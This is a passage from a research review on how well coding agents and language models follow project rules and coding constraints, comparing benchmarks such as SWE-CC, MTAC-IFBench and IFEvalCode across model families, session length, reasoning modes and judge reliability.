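Better models don't reliably write faster code. Across 13 models from 2026, success on recent programming contests correlated strongly with fewer maintainability problems (−0.96) but only weakly with EvalPerf efficiency scores (0.22). Rua and colleagues also found no significant link between a model's accuracy and the speed of its accepted programs, although GPT-6 Astra led on both.

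A simpler option is to generate several correct programs, measure them and keep the fastest. In Kadam's tests, the method that chose among several answers ranked them by linter warnings rather than speed. The review found no study that chose among answers by measured instruction count.

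## Coding agents working under project rules over many turns

A coding agent has to follow more rules, and for longer, than a model that writes a single function. The rules come from several places, the agent may take dozens of steps, and the user may change a rule halfway through. None of the studies below tested agents on GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5 models, so the absolute rates they report may be out of date.

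### How rules reach an agent

An agent consists of a language model and a program that gives it tools. At each step, the program sends the model one long text, called its context, and the model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running a command. Rules can enter the context in several ways:

- The company behind the agent writes a system prompt, which holds standing instructions for every session.
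- The project's policy file holds its own standing rules, and the program loads it automatically.
- The user states rules in a request. A request and the work that follows it make up one turn.
- The agent may open other documents, such as a guide for contributors.
- Existing code shows how the project does things, often without stating a rule.

Claude Code originally loaded only CLAUDE.md. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it now reads AGENTS.md in projects that have no CLAUDE.md.

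Rules that exist only in code are easy to miss. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens. Its main function repairs certain malformed characters before encoding the text. An agent added a second way to encode text but left out the repair, and its code still passed all 18 tests.

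### What projects ask for

Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories in October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their main folder. Among the 89 most popular, 59.6% did. The median project's instructions were 818 words long.

Rules about code conventions and quality appeared in 74.4% of the projects with such files, rules about building the software in 72.6%, and rules about the agent's own workflow in 67.3%. These figures are rough because a language model sorted the statements by subject, and a human reviewer agreed with its choices only 43–50% of the time.

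About 78% of the projects prohibited something, and 74.0% of all directives gave no reason. A reason could help an agent work out what a rule covers when that is unclear, as it was in Tang's ban on `urllib`. The census didn't measure whether agents follow explained rules more often.

Projects also differ in what they require. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* collected 823 rules from 12 Python projects and found that only 12 of the rules closely resembled one in another project. For example, Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask forbids one. An agent therefore can't rely on general habits and has to read each project's rules.

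### Three reasons for a broken rule

*ContextCov* distinguished rules that a model overlooks from rules it overrides. In a long session, a model can overlook a rule because it never read the rule or has forgotten it.

| Reason | What happened | How to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Never read | The rule never entered the context | Check a log of what the agent opened, or supply the rule directly and see if compliance improves |
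| Forgotten | The rule was in the context but lost its influence, or the program dropped it to save space | Repeat the rule late in the session, or continue the same work in a fresh session |
| Overridden | The rule still had influence, but a default, existing code or another instruction outweighed it | Remove the competing pattern and keep everything else the same |

### Rules that the agent never reads

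The benchmark in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, called SWE-CC, can identify agents that never read the rules. It uses 500 real bug reports from the 12 projects. The agent must fix the bug and prepare a pull request, which is a proposed change with a description for the project's maintainers. Programs then check the code, the description and a log of the agent's actions against the project's rules. One Django rule concerns tests of true-or-false values:

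```python
self.assertTrue(is_valid)        # breaks the rule
self.assertIs(is_valid, True)    # complies
```

The researchers ran four models from 2026 in two agent programs. In one setting, they put the web address of the project's guidelines in the prompt and told the agent to consult them. In the other, they used the prompt to tell the agent to read a local file listing all the rules.

| Average over all models and programs | Web address | Local file |
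|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent obtained text from the rules | 12.6% | 91.6% |
| Applicable rules followed | 56.9% | 65.7% |
| Bugs fixed | 82.8% | 82.2% |

When agents were given only the address of the guidelines, 71% of runs included no attempt to open them, and more than half of the attempts retrieved nothing useful. Providing the guidelines as a local file prevented only about a fifth of the violations. Even when nearly all agents had opened the file, they broke about a third of the applicable rules, so most violations have a cause other than not seeing the guidelines.

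The benefit of the file depended on the kind of rule. These are the results for OpenHands, one of the two agent programs:

| Rules about | Followed, web address | Followed, local file |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Special cases, such as large data files | 72.8% | 69.3% |
| Tests | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Commits (saved changes) and their messages | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Documentation and docstrings | 62.2% | 62.6% |
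| General code quality, such as passing a linter | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| Pull request details | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 20.6% | 30.7% |

Agents followed most style rules without reading them, probably because those rules match what models write by default. Commit rules are often arbitrary choices that an agent can't guess, and agents followed 90% of them once they had the rules file. Having the file barely improved compliance with documentation rules, so failing to read those rules can't be the main reason agents break them.

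Some recorded violations are false. Human reviewers accepted 87.2% of a sample of 150 checks, and 64% of all checks only approximate their rule.

The paper's headline figure, that agents break 43.1% of applicable rules, doesn't appear to be limited to successful fixes. In runs that fixed the bug, agents broke an average of 7.7 of 22.6 applicable rules, or 34%. About half of these violations occurred during the work, such as not running the test suite before committing. A check of the final code would miss them, but they are also weak evidence of whether agents follow constraints on the code itself.

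He and colleagues found a similar gap between working code and complete contributions. They gave three smaller models 121 tasks in six Python projects. Without extra guidance, the agents met 88–96% of norms about the program's behaviour but only 25–34% of norms about tests, documentation, changelogs and style. One agent extended the template library Jinja and passed all 171 tests, but left out the changelog entry that the contributor guide requires.

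The researchers then used a system called RepoNorm to extract norms from each project's documents and code and supply them to the agents as files. This raised compliance with the second group to 33–49%. The agents chose which files to open, so some of the remaining failures could involve norms they never read.

### Compliance over a long session

*MTAC-IFBench* tests whether agents keep following rules as a project develops. In each of its 100 projects, a user asks for a basic program and then adds or changes features over five to ten turns, averaging seven. A policy file contains up to eight constraints, and each request adds or replaces up to two. A constraint stays in force until the user replaces it.

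After every turn, scripts and judge agents check all the constraints in force, about 13 on average. This adds up to 91 checks per project, but many are repeats, because a constraint that lasts seven turns is checked seven times. A seven-turn project can have at most 22 different constraints.

The researchers tested 11 models in Claude Code. Averaging their published scores gives:

| Turns | Compliance rate | Full-compliance rate |
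|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 77.9% | 14.4% |
| 3–4 | 73.0% | 4.9% |
| 5–6 | 69.1% | 1.6% |
| 7–8 | 67.3% | 0.9% |
| 9–10 | 63.2% | 0.4% |

Full compliance would fall even if agents followed each constraint equally well throughout, because constraints accumulate and each one is another chance to fail.

The compliance rate is better evidence of a real decline, but forgetting may not be the cause. The scripts run on the whole project, so a badly named function from turn 2 can make the naming check fail in every later turn. Only the longer projects, which may be harder, reach turns 9 and 10. Eight of the models also ran in OpenCode, another agent program. Their average compliance rate fell by 11.6 points between the first and last turns there, compared with 14.3 points in Claude Code.

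*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) avoided some of these problems by studying one simple rule. In 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent had to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. A script checked each function separately. Without the rule, none of 1,669 functions had the comment, so all compliance came from the rule.

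McMillan varied how the policy files presented it:

| What varied | Values | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25 to 500 lines | 60.0–67.7% |
| Position of the rule | Top to bottom of a 250-line file | 61.8–67.7% |
| Number of policy files | One, two or four | 61.7–68.2% |
| Contradictory instruction in a second file | Absent or present | 63.7% and 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable. A further analysis favoured no effect for length and contradiction, but position and the number of files could still have an effect smaller than about six percentage points. The results don't cover much longer files or more complicated rules, but they suggest that shortening an ordinary policy file won't improve compliance much.

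The task affected compliance much more. The agent complied in 71.3% of functions when it built a new dashboard but in only 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. The study included only one task that mainly changed existing code, so it can't show whether such work is generally harder.

Compliance also fell during a session, with each additional function lowering the odds by 5.6% on average. At that rate, an agent with a 75% chance of marking its first function would have a 56% chance of marking its sixteenth. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and hadn't planned to test it. The pattern also varied by task, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady decline.

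A change in the kind of code can't fully explain the decline. On the dashboard task, compliance fell from 98% among the agent's first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards, even within one kind of file, which defines reusable parts of a page.

In sessions where the agent left out the comment at least once, it still included the comment in 55.0% of the functions that followed, so complete forgetting doesn't explain the omissions well either. Each function without the comment may have become an example for the next one, which the agent sometimes followed instead of the rule.

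*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that most models complied less in longer runs. Harder tasks usually need more steps, so this doesn't show that run length caused the failures. The benchmark has 217 tasks with about 33 checks each. Eight models from around late 2025 passed 80–86% of the checks, but they passed every check on only 10–28% of tasks.

None of these studies compared an agent continuing a long session with one starting afresh from the same code and all the rules in force, which would test forgetting directly. Researchers could copy a project after its eighth turn and give both agents the next request. If the fresh agent complied more often, the long history would be the likely cause.

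### Lasting, changing and conflicting rules

In *MTAC-IFBench*, agents complied almost perfectly with constraints on file encoding and file location. They did much worse on naming, exact quantities and paradigm, a category that includes limits on unnecessary error handling. The paper charts these results but does not give exact rates.

Meeting the easy constraints may show little about whether an agent follows rules. One requires files in UTF-8, the encoding most programs use by default. A rule that every code file must contain exactly four comment lines is harder, because the agent has to count and any later edit can break the rule. Naming rules have to hold for every new name in every file.

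Compliance also declined less over successive turns for constraints in the policy file than for those in user requests. The policy-file constraints never changed during a project, which may have made them easier to follow. But a smaller test on 30 projects moved the same constraints to the system prompt or the first user request, and compliance was usually best when they stayed in the policy file. This supports putting lasting rules there, although the test doesn't show why it helps.

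Agents found it harder to follow a changed constraint than a new one. The researchers suggest that the old version interferes with the new one. A changed rule may also be harder to follow because it requires more work. If the user switches from snake_case to camelCase in turn 5, the agent may have to rename everything it wrote in the first four turns, and one missed name could fail the check. Applying the change only to new files would separate the two explanations.

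Ding and colleagues tested which instructions models follow when two conflict, using 32 tasks that each contained one conflicting pair. When the user's request contradicted the project's documentation, models followed the user in 67–96% of cases. When the system prompt contradicted the documentation, they followed the system prompt in 61–94%. An agent can therefore read a policy file and still not follow it when another instruction contradicts it.

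The contradictory instruction in McMillan's experiment had no such effect, perhaps because both instructions came from policy files. The contradictory instruction was also a general request to avoid comments inside functions, while the tested rule required one particular comment, so an agent could reasonably treat that rule as an exception.

### Structural rules and working code

Agents can also follow the rules but write code that doesn't work. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) tested this by asking agents to build the same web service under different structural constraints. A fixed API contract specified 19 operations, such as posting an article or following a user, and the exact format of each request and reply. The same 291 checks therefore applied to every version, whatever its internal structure.

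The researchers created 80 tasks by combining eight web frameworks (libraries for building web services) with ten sets of constraints. These could require the agent to:

- divide the code into four layers, with each layer depending only on the one below
- store data in a particular database, PostgreSQL or SQLite
- access the database through a particular library, which represents its records as objects.

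Eight combinations of model and agent program passed more than half the checks without structural constraints. Their average scores fell as constraints were added:

| Structural constraints | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| One | 67% |
| Two | 53% |
| Three | 49% |

The loss of about 30 points came mostly from incorrect programs rather than constraint violations, despite the paper's title. A program that violated a structural constraint scored zero, but without that penalty the average loss would still have been 28 points. In a closer analysis of one model, faulty logic accounted for 71% of failed runs and constraint violations for 1%. However, the structural checks were lenient. For example, a program could pass with three of the four layers, and importing the database library counted as using it.

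The constraints probably made the task harder. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19.3 points and requiring SQLite by 14.3. An agent that doesn't have to use a database can keep its articles in memory, which avoids database queries and the mistakes that come with them. Requiring the layers lowered scores by 9.1 points, but requiring the database libraries lowered them by at most 1.5. A study could measure the effect of the constraint itself by comparing agents that must use PostgreSQL with agents that must use a database but can choose which one.

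The framework also affected pass rates. Three models passed about half the checks with Express, Koa or Flask, but only about a quarter with Django or FastAPI, which rely more on built-in conventions.

Dente and colleagues also created 20 tasks from versions of the service that already had layers and a database. They removed one or more features, such as comments, and asked agents to restore them. Depending on the model and agent program, 13–55% of attempts passed all the tests.

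The researchers conclude that the difficulties persist in existing projects. However, they didn't compare these projects with unstructured versions, so the results don't show that structure caused the failures. All seven combinations with results for both kinds of task did better on existing projects than when they built the service from scratch under all three constraints. They had less code to write and could see from the existing code how to fit the required structure.

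## How failure rates differ across model families

No model family leads every benchmark of coding constraints, and the gaps between the best models are often smaller than the likely measurement error. The table gives selected scores from IFEvalCode (Yang et al.), MultiCodeIF, CIFE and MTAC-IFBench. Scores are comparable only within a column, because each benchmark uses different tasks and counts compliance differently.

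| | IFEvalCode, English prompts | MultiCodeIF | CIFE | MTAC-IFBench, in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published July 2025 | Closed models tested May 2025 | Published December 2025 | Published September 2026 |
| What the score counts | Answers that pass the constraint check | Tasks whose single constraint is met | Answers that meet all of about 7 constraints | Constraints met, averaged over turns |
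| Claude | 3.5 Sonnet 20.0%, 3.7 Sonnet 22.6% | 3.7 Sonnet 63.0% | None tested | Opus 4.6 78.6%, Haiku 4.5 64.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 20.5%, GPT-4.1 23.0% | GPT-4o 62.1% | GPT-4o 65.6%, o3-mini 84.0% | None tested |
| DeepSeek | V3 21.7%, R1 18.8% | V3 61.3%, R1 60.4% | Coder 33B 35.8% | V4-Pro 74.7%, V4-Flash 70.0% |
| Qwen | Qwen3-1.7B 13.3%, Qwen3-32B 24.2% | Qwen3-1.7B 44.8% | Qwen3-8B 63.8% | 3.6-Plus 68.8%, 3.5-27B 60.6% |
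| Llama | 3.1 8B 10.6% | 3.2 3B 46.8% | 3.1 8B 41.9%, 3.3 70B 58.6% | None tested |
| GLM | None tested | None tested | None tested | 5.2 80.4%, 5.1 76.5% |
| Others | Grok 3 18.8% | None tested | Phi-4 63.7%, Mistral Small 3.1 60.7% | Kimi K2.6 73.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 71.0%, Seed 2.0 Pro 66.9% |

### Whether Claude models do better

Yang and colleagues write in an appendix that no model is reliable on every kind of constraint. They also write that Claude models are slightly better than others, which their scores don't support. With English prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored just below GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B. With Chinese prompts, it scored 21.6%, compared with 24.7% for GPT-4.1 and 23.7% for Qwen3-32B. These results don't show that Claude is worse either, because each score covers about 800 tasks and so has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points.

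The benchmark's annotators removed tasks that half of a group of models could already answer. The group included Claude 3.7, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so removing these tasks may have lowered their scores relative to models outside the group.

The programming language also matters far more than the model family in this benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the constraint check on 43.0% of Shell tasks but only 3.9% of C# tasks, and GPT-4.1 passed on 52.0% and 3.9%, respectively. No model exceeded 7% in C#. Averaging over eight languages hides some of the difference between models because nearly all of them fail in C# and C++.

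On MultiCodeIF, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first, 0.9 points ahead of GPT-4o. The lead comes entirely from code quality, where Claude scored 67% and GPT-4o 50%. Scores in that category are whole percentages, so it probably has 100 of the 1,526 tasks. If so, Claude, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are within 0.3 points of one another on the remaining tasks, at about 63%. GPT-4-Turbo judged code quality, so a judge's preference for models from its own company can't explain Claude's advantage there.

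Later tests are somewhat more favourable to Claude. On the real-world tasks of SWE-IF, which fixed rules score, Claude 4 Opus met 85.6% of constraints and GPT-5 met 81.8%. Among the 12 models that Huang and colleagues tested as coding agents in 2026, three of the top four were Claude models:

| Model | All rules | Default-opposing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% |
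| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 76.7% | 71.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.1% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% |

Only about a sixth of those verdicts concern code style, so the order may be different for naming or layout.

In *MTAC-IFBench*, GLM-5.2 scored 1.8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6. GLM's developer, Zhipu AI, employs several of the benchmark's researchers, and some of the tasks come from Zhipu's earlier benchmarks. A test by another group would be more convincing, though these ties don't show that the result is biased. GLM-5.2 led by 3.4 points in the first two turns of a session, but the two models were nearly level in turns 9 and 10, at 76.1% and 76.2%.

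Claude Haiku 4.5 came tenth of 11 in the same test, 14 points below Opus 4.6. The evidence therefore supports a modest advantage in some tests for the larger Claude models, but not for the whole family.

### Different weaknesses

Models with nearly equal averages can fail on different kinds of constraint. On MultiCodeIF, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on algorithms (69.7%) and coding style (60.6%), but only 27% on code quality. It scored 48.3% on scenario constraints, such as writing for an algorithm competition, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 76.7%.

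R1 leads GPT-4o in style by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. Its low score for code quality is harder to attribute to chance. Truncation may have caused it, since *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* reports a limit of 4,096 output tokens for open models and R1 writes long reasoning before its answer. But truncation should also have hurt R1 on algorithms, where it came first. R1's settings are unclear, because the paper lists a single NVIDIA A10 graphics card, which has far too little memory to run a 671-billion-parameter model.

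The judge model's scoring preferences may matter more. There is no fixed rule for scoring code quality, and GPT-4-Turbo may have marked down the way R1 writes code for reasons a human programmer wouldn't share. Human ratings of the same answers would show whether it did.

Among coding agents, the clearest difference is in how well models keep following constraints over a long session. In *MTAC-IFBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro began almost level with Claude Opus 4.6 but fell much further:

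| Model | Turns 1–2 | Turns 9–10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8% | 76.1% | −9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 76.2% | −6.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 58.2% | −23.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.7% | 62.5% | −18.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 49.7% | −22.7 |

Gemini also had the highest full-compliance rate in the first two turns, 28.1%, but it never met every constraint in any turn after the sixth. It looks like one of the best models in the test for short jobs and one of the worst for long ones.

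Huang and colleagues found the widest gap between models in code style. The lowest-scoring model met 68.8% of style rules and the highest met 93.5%. For conditional rules, such as running a check whenever a configuration file changes, the range was only 78.1% to 88.2%.

Models with similar compliance rates can also differ in how often their compliant code is correct. In CIFE, GPT-4o met every constraint in 65.6% of its answers and Qwen3-8B in 63.8%. But 47.9% of GPT-4o's answers were both fully compliant and correct, compared with 31.0% of Qwen3-8B's.

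### What size changes

Larger models usually comply more, but only in some families. IFEvalCode includes several sizes of four older families of code models:

| Family | Constraint check passed, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.5B 8.5%, 1.5B 11.4%, 3B 14.4%, 7B 16.0%, 14B 17.9%, 32B 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3B 6.3%, 6.7B 12.3%, 33B 12.3% |
| CodeLlama | 7B 13.1%, 13B 12.7%, 34B 8.4% |
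| Granite-Coder | 3B 8.9%, 8B 8.4%, 20B 9.4%, 34B 8.4% |

Compliance rose with each increase in model size for Qwen2.5-Coder but hardly changed for IBM's Granite-Coder. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, the share of tasks with correct code roughly tripled, from 9.3% to 29.9%, while compliance rose about two and a half times.

Training can matter more than size. The extra training on constrained tasks described earlier raised the 32B Qwen model's score by at least 7.9 points, more than the 6.3-point gap between the 3B and 32B versions. In CIFE, Granite 3.1 8B met every constraint in 30.9% of answers, and Granite 3.3 8B in 39.3%. Qwen3-8B also did better than Llama 3.3 70B, which is almost nine times as large.

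Gunnu and colleagues put o3-mini at about 3.8 billion parameters and GPT-4o at about 175 billion, and conclude that reasoning ability can outweigh scale. OpenAI hasn't published either model's size, so the comparison can't support that conclusion. The Qwen and Llama results are better evidence that a small model can beat a larger one.

Small models have the most trouble with constraints that leave room for interpretation. On MultiCodeIF, Qwen3-1.7B was only 7.9 points behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet at using a requested language, library or feature. The gap was 41.6 points for following example code and 65 points for code quality.

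### What reasoning changes

Gunnu and colleagues found that reasoning models followed constraints more often. In their cleanest comparison, between two versions of Granite 3.3 8B, the full-compliance rate rose from 39.3% to 44.9% with reasoning, and the share of answers that were both fully compliant and correct rose from 15.2% to 20.0%. The gap between o3-mini and GPT-4o is larger, but those models differ in much more than reasoning.

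IFEvalCode seems to show the opposite. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a written reasoning stage, called thinking mode, and most of them passed the constraint check less often when they used it:

| Qwen3 model | English, thinking off → on | English without PHP and Shell | Chinese, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 12.7% → 4.9% | 13.4% → 5.5% | 14.2% → 5.6% |
| 1.7B | 13.3% → 9.0% | 12.4% → 9.5% | 16.0% → 3.5% |
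| 4B | 18.0% → 10.7% | 15.9% → 11.1% | 21.2% → 3.1% |
| 14B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 17.0% → 19.0% | 23.6% → 7.2% |
| 235B | 19.3% → 14.8% | 17.2% → 16.5% | 20.9% → 2.6% |

The table leaves out three sizes with doubtful English results. The 32B model has identical rows for the two modes, and the 8B model without thinking scored exactly zero in TypeScript on both correctness and compliance. The 30B model appears to improve with thinking, from 16.0% to 18.1%, but its scores without thinking look like another model's scores with thinking. It passed the check on only 2% of PHP tasks in English, compared with 29% in Chinese. Someone may have run it in the wrong mode or labelled it with the wrong one.

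Much of the apparent harm from thinking in English comes from two programming languages, PHP and Shell. In PHP, thinking lowered the 14B model's score from 20% to 4%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 6% compared with 24% for DeepSeek-V3. Without PHP and Shell, the 14B model did slightly better with thinking, the 235B model did about equally well in both modes, and R1 scored higher than V3 (20.6% to 19.2%). The three smallest Qwen models still did worse with thinking.

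Without thinking, compliance differed little between English and Chinese prompts. With thinking, the 235B model's compliance was 14.8% in English and 2.6% in Chinese, yet its Chinese answers were correct more often with thinking (31.7%) than without (27.3%). Truncation is therefore unlikely to explain the larger models' low compliance, because a truncated program would normally fail its output tests too. It could still explain the smallest models' low compliance, since their correctness in Chinese also fell.

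A fault in separating the code from the surrounding reasoning before scoring would fit the pattern better. If the correctness tests received only the code but the constraint check also received the reasoning, a check that counts lines or looks for a forbidden word would fail compliant code. Rescoring the saved answers with the reasoning removed would test this explanation.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) removed the reasoning before scoring and found much smaller effects. The study used IFEval, which has 541 prompts for general text with constraints that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. With thinking, the share of prompts on which Qwen3 met every constraint fell by 0.6 to 3.5 points, depending on the model's size. Qwen3-32B lost 2.2 points, compared with 18 on IFEvalCode's Chinese prompts. The tasks differ, but a gap this large is another reason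 to doubt the Chinese scores.

The small averages conceal larger changes in both directions. Between 10% and 20% of prompts switched between success and failure when Qwen3 used thinking. It did better on constraints that require counting or coordinating parts of an answer, and worse on those that depend on an exact local form, where one stray character causes a failure:

| Kind of constraint | Qwen3, change with thinking | Hunyuan, change with thinking |
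|---|---|---|
| Counting and coordination | +5.3 points | +10.6 to +20.1 points |
| Exact local form | −8.5 points | −5.3 to −9.6 points |

Senthil Kumar formed these groups after seeing Qwen3's results, so the Qwen3 column partly reflects how the groups were chosen. The test on Tencent's Hunyuan models is more informative because the groups were already fixed, and all four models showed the same pattern. If the pattern holds for code, which this study didn't test, thinking might help models stay within a limit on the number of functions but make them worse at following rules for docstring punctuation.

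Longer answers explain much of the loss on exact form, since they contain more places to make a mistake. When only pairs of answers of similar length were compared, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to around 2. In the counting group, a model can discuss a constraint at length and still break it, since how closely the reasoning addressed the constraint barely predicted success.

An earlier study, *When Thinking Fails* (2025), reports a manual review of all 541 IFEval prompts and more than 1,000 from another benchmark. Reasoning helped in some cases and hurt in others, which is another reason not to conclude that reasoning models are generally better or worse at following constraints.

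### How reliable the rankings are

The program that runs an agent, often called its harness, can change the order of models. *MTAC-IFBench* ran eight of its 11 models in both Claude Code and OpenCode:

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 80.4% | 76.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.5% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 74.7% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 70.0% | 63.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 68.8% | 68.0% |
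| Seed 2.0 Pro | 66.9% | 67.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 60.6% | 61.8% |

The first three places stayed the same, but V4-Flash dropped from fourth to sixth. Claude Opus 4.6 ran only in Claude Code, so it is unknown whether the gap between it and GLM-5.2 would hold in OpenCode.

The judge model can matter even more. When Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 recheck a small sample of GPT-5.2's verdicts, the two judges agreed barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa 0.16). Changing the judge lowered Seed 2.0 Pro's pass rate by 40 points and raised those of Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 by 33. The sample averaged fewer than ten verdicts per model, so the size of these swings is very uncertain, but they show that changing the judge could easily reorder models whose scores differ by one or two points.

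Fixed checks avoid this problem, but there were few of them. The models' ranking on rules that can be checked with a syntax tree had a correlation of only 0.23 with their overall ranking, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical. Each model had about 31 verdicts on these rules, too few to tell which ranking better reflects how well models follow constraints on form.

Chance also affects rankings. Huang and colleagues ran every task three times, and a model's score on the same task varied by 15.6 points on average. Averaging over 60 tasks and three runs cancels much of this variation, so their comparison of it with the 13.7-point gap between the first and last models overall overstates the problem. Even so, they couldn't separate any two neighbouring models in the ranking. MultiCodeIF used one answer per task, which leaves more room for chance.

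### The newest models

No code benchmark appears to have published compliance scores for Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 by early December 2026. Speed tests cover some of these models but don't measure whether they follow constraints. The small experiment on existing code and written rules included GPT-6 Sol but covered only a few choices in short functions.

The closest results for Fable 5 come from writing documents. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, gave 17 models a topic and a list of constraints. In some tasks each constraint applied to one section, such as writing it in German. In others, every constraint applied to the whole document. Scores run from 0 to 1:

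| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Fable 5 scored below the older Opus 4.8 in both columns, so a newer and more capable model doesn't necessarily follow constraints better. GPT-5 nano, a small model, was far behind on sections but level with GPT-5.5 on whole documents. Many coding constraints, such as naming conventions, apply to a whole program, so benchmarks of single functions and benchmarks of complete projects could rank models differently.

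Google's Gemma 4 31B, which judged these tasks, matched human verdicts only moderately well, with an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect. Some documents also had to contain code blocks. On the constraints for those blocks, Kimi K3 scored 0.98 and three other leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.83, although the four models' averages on sections were much closer.
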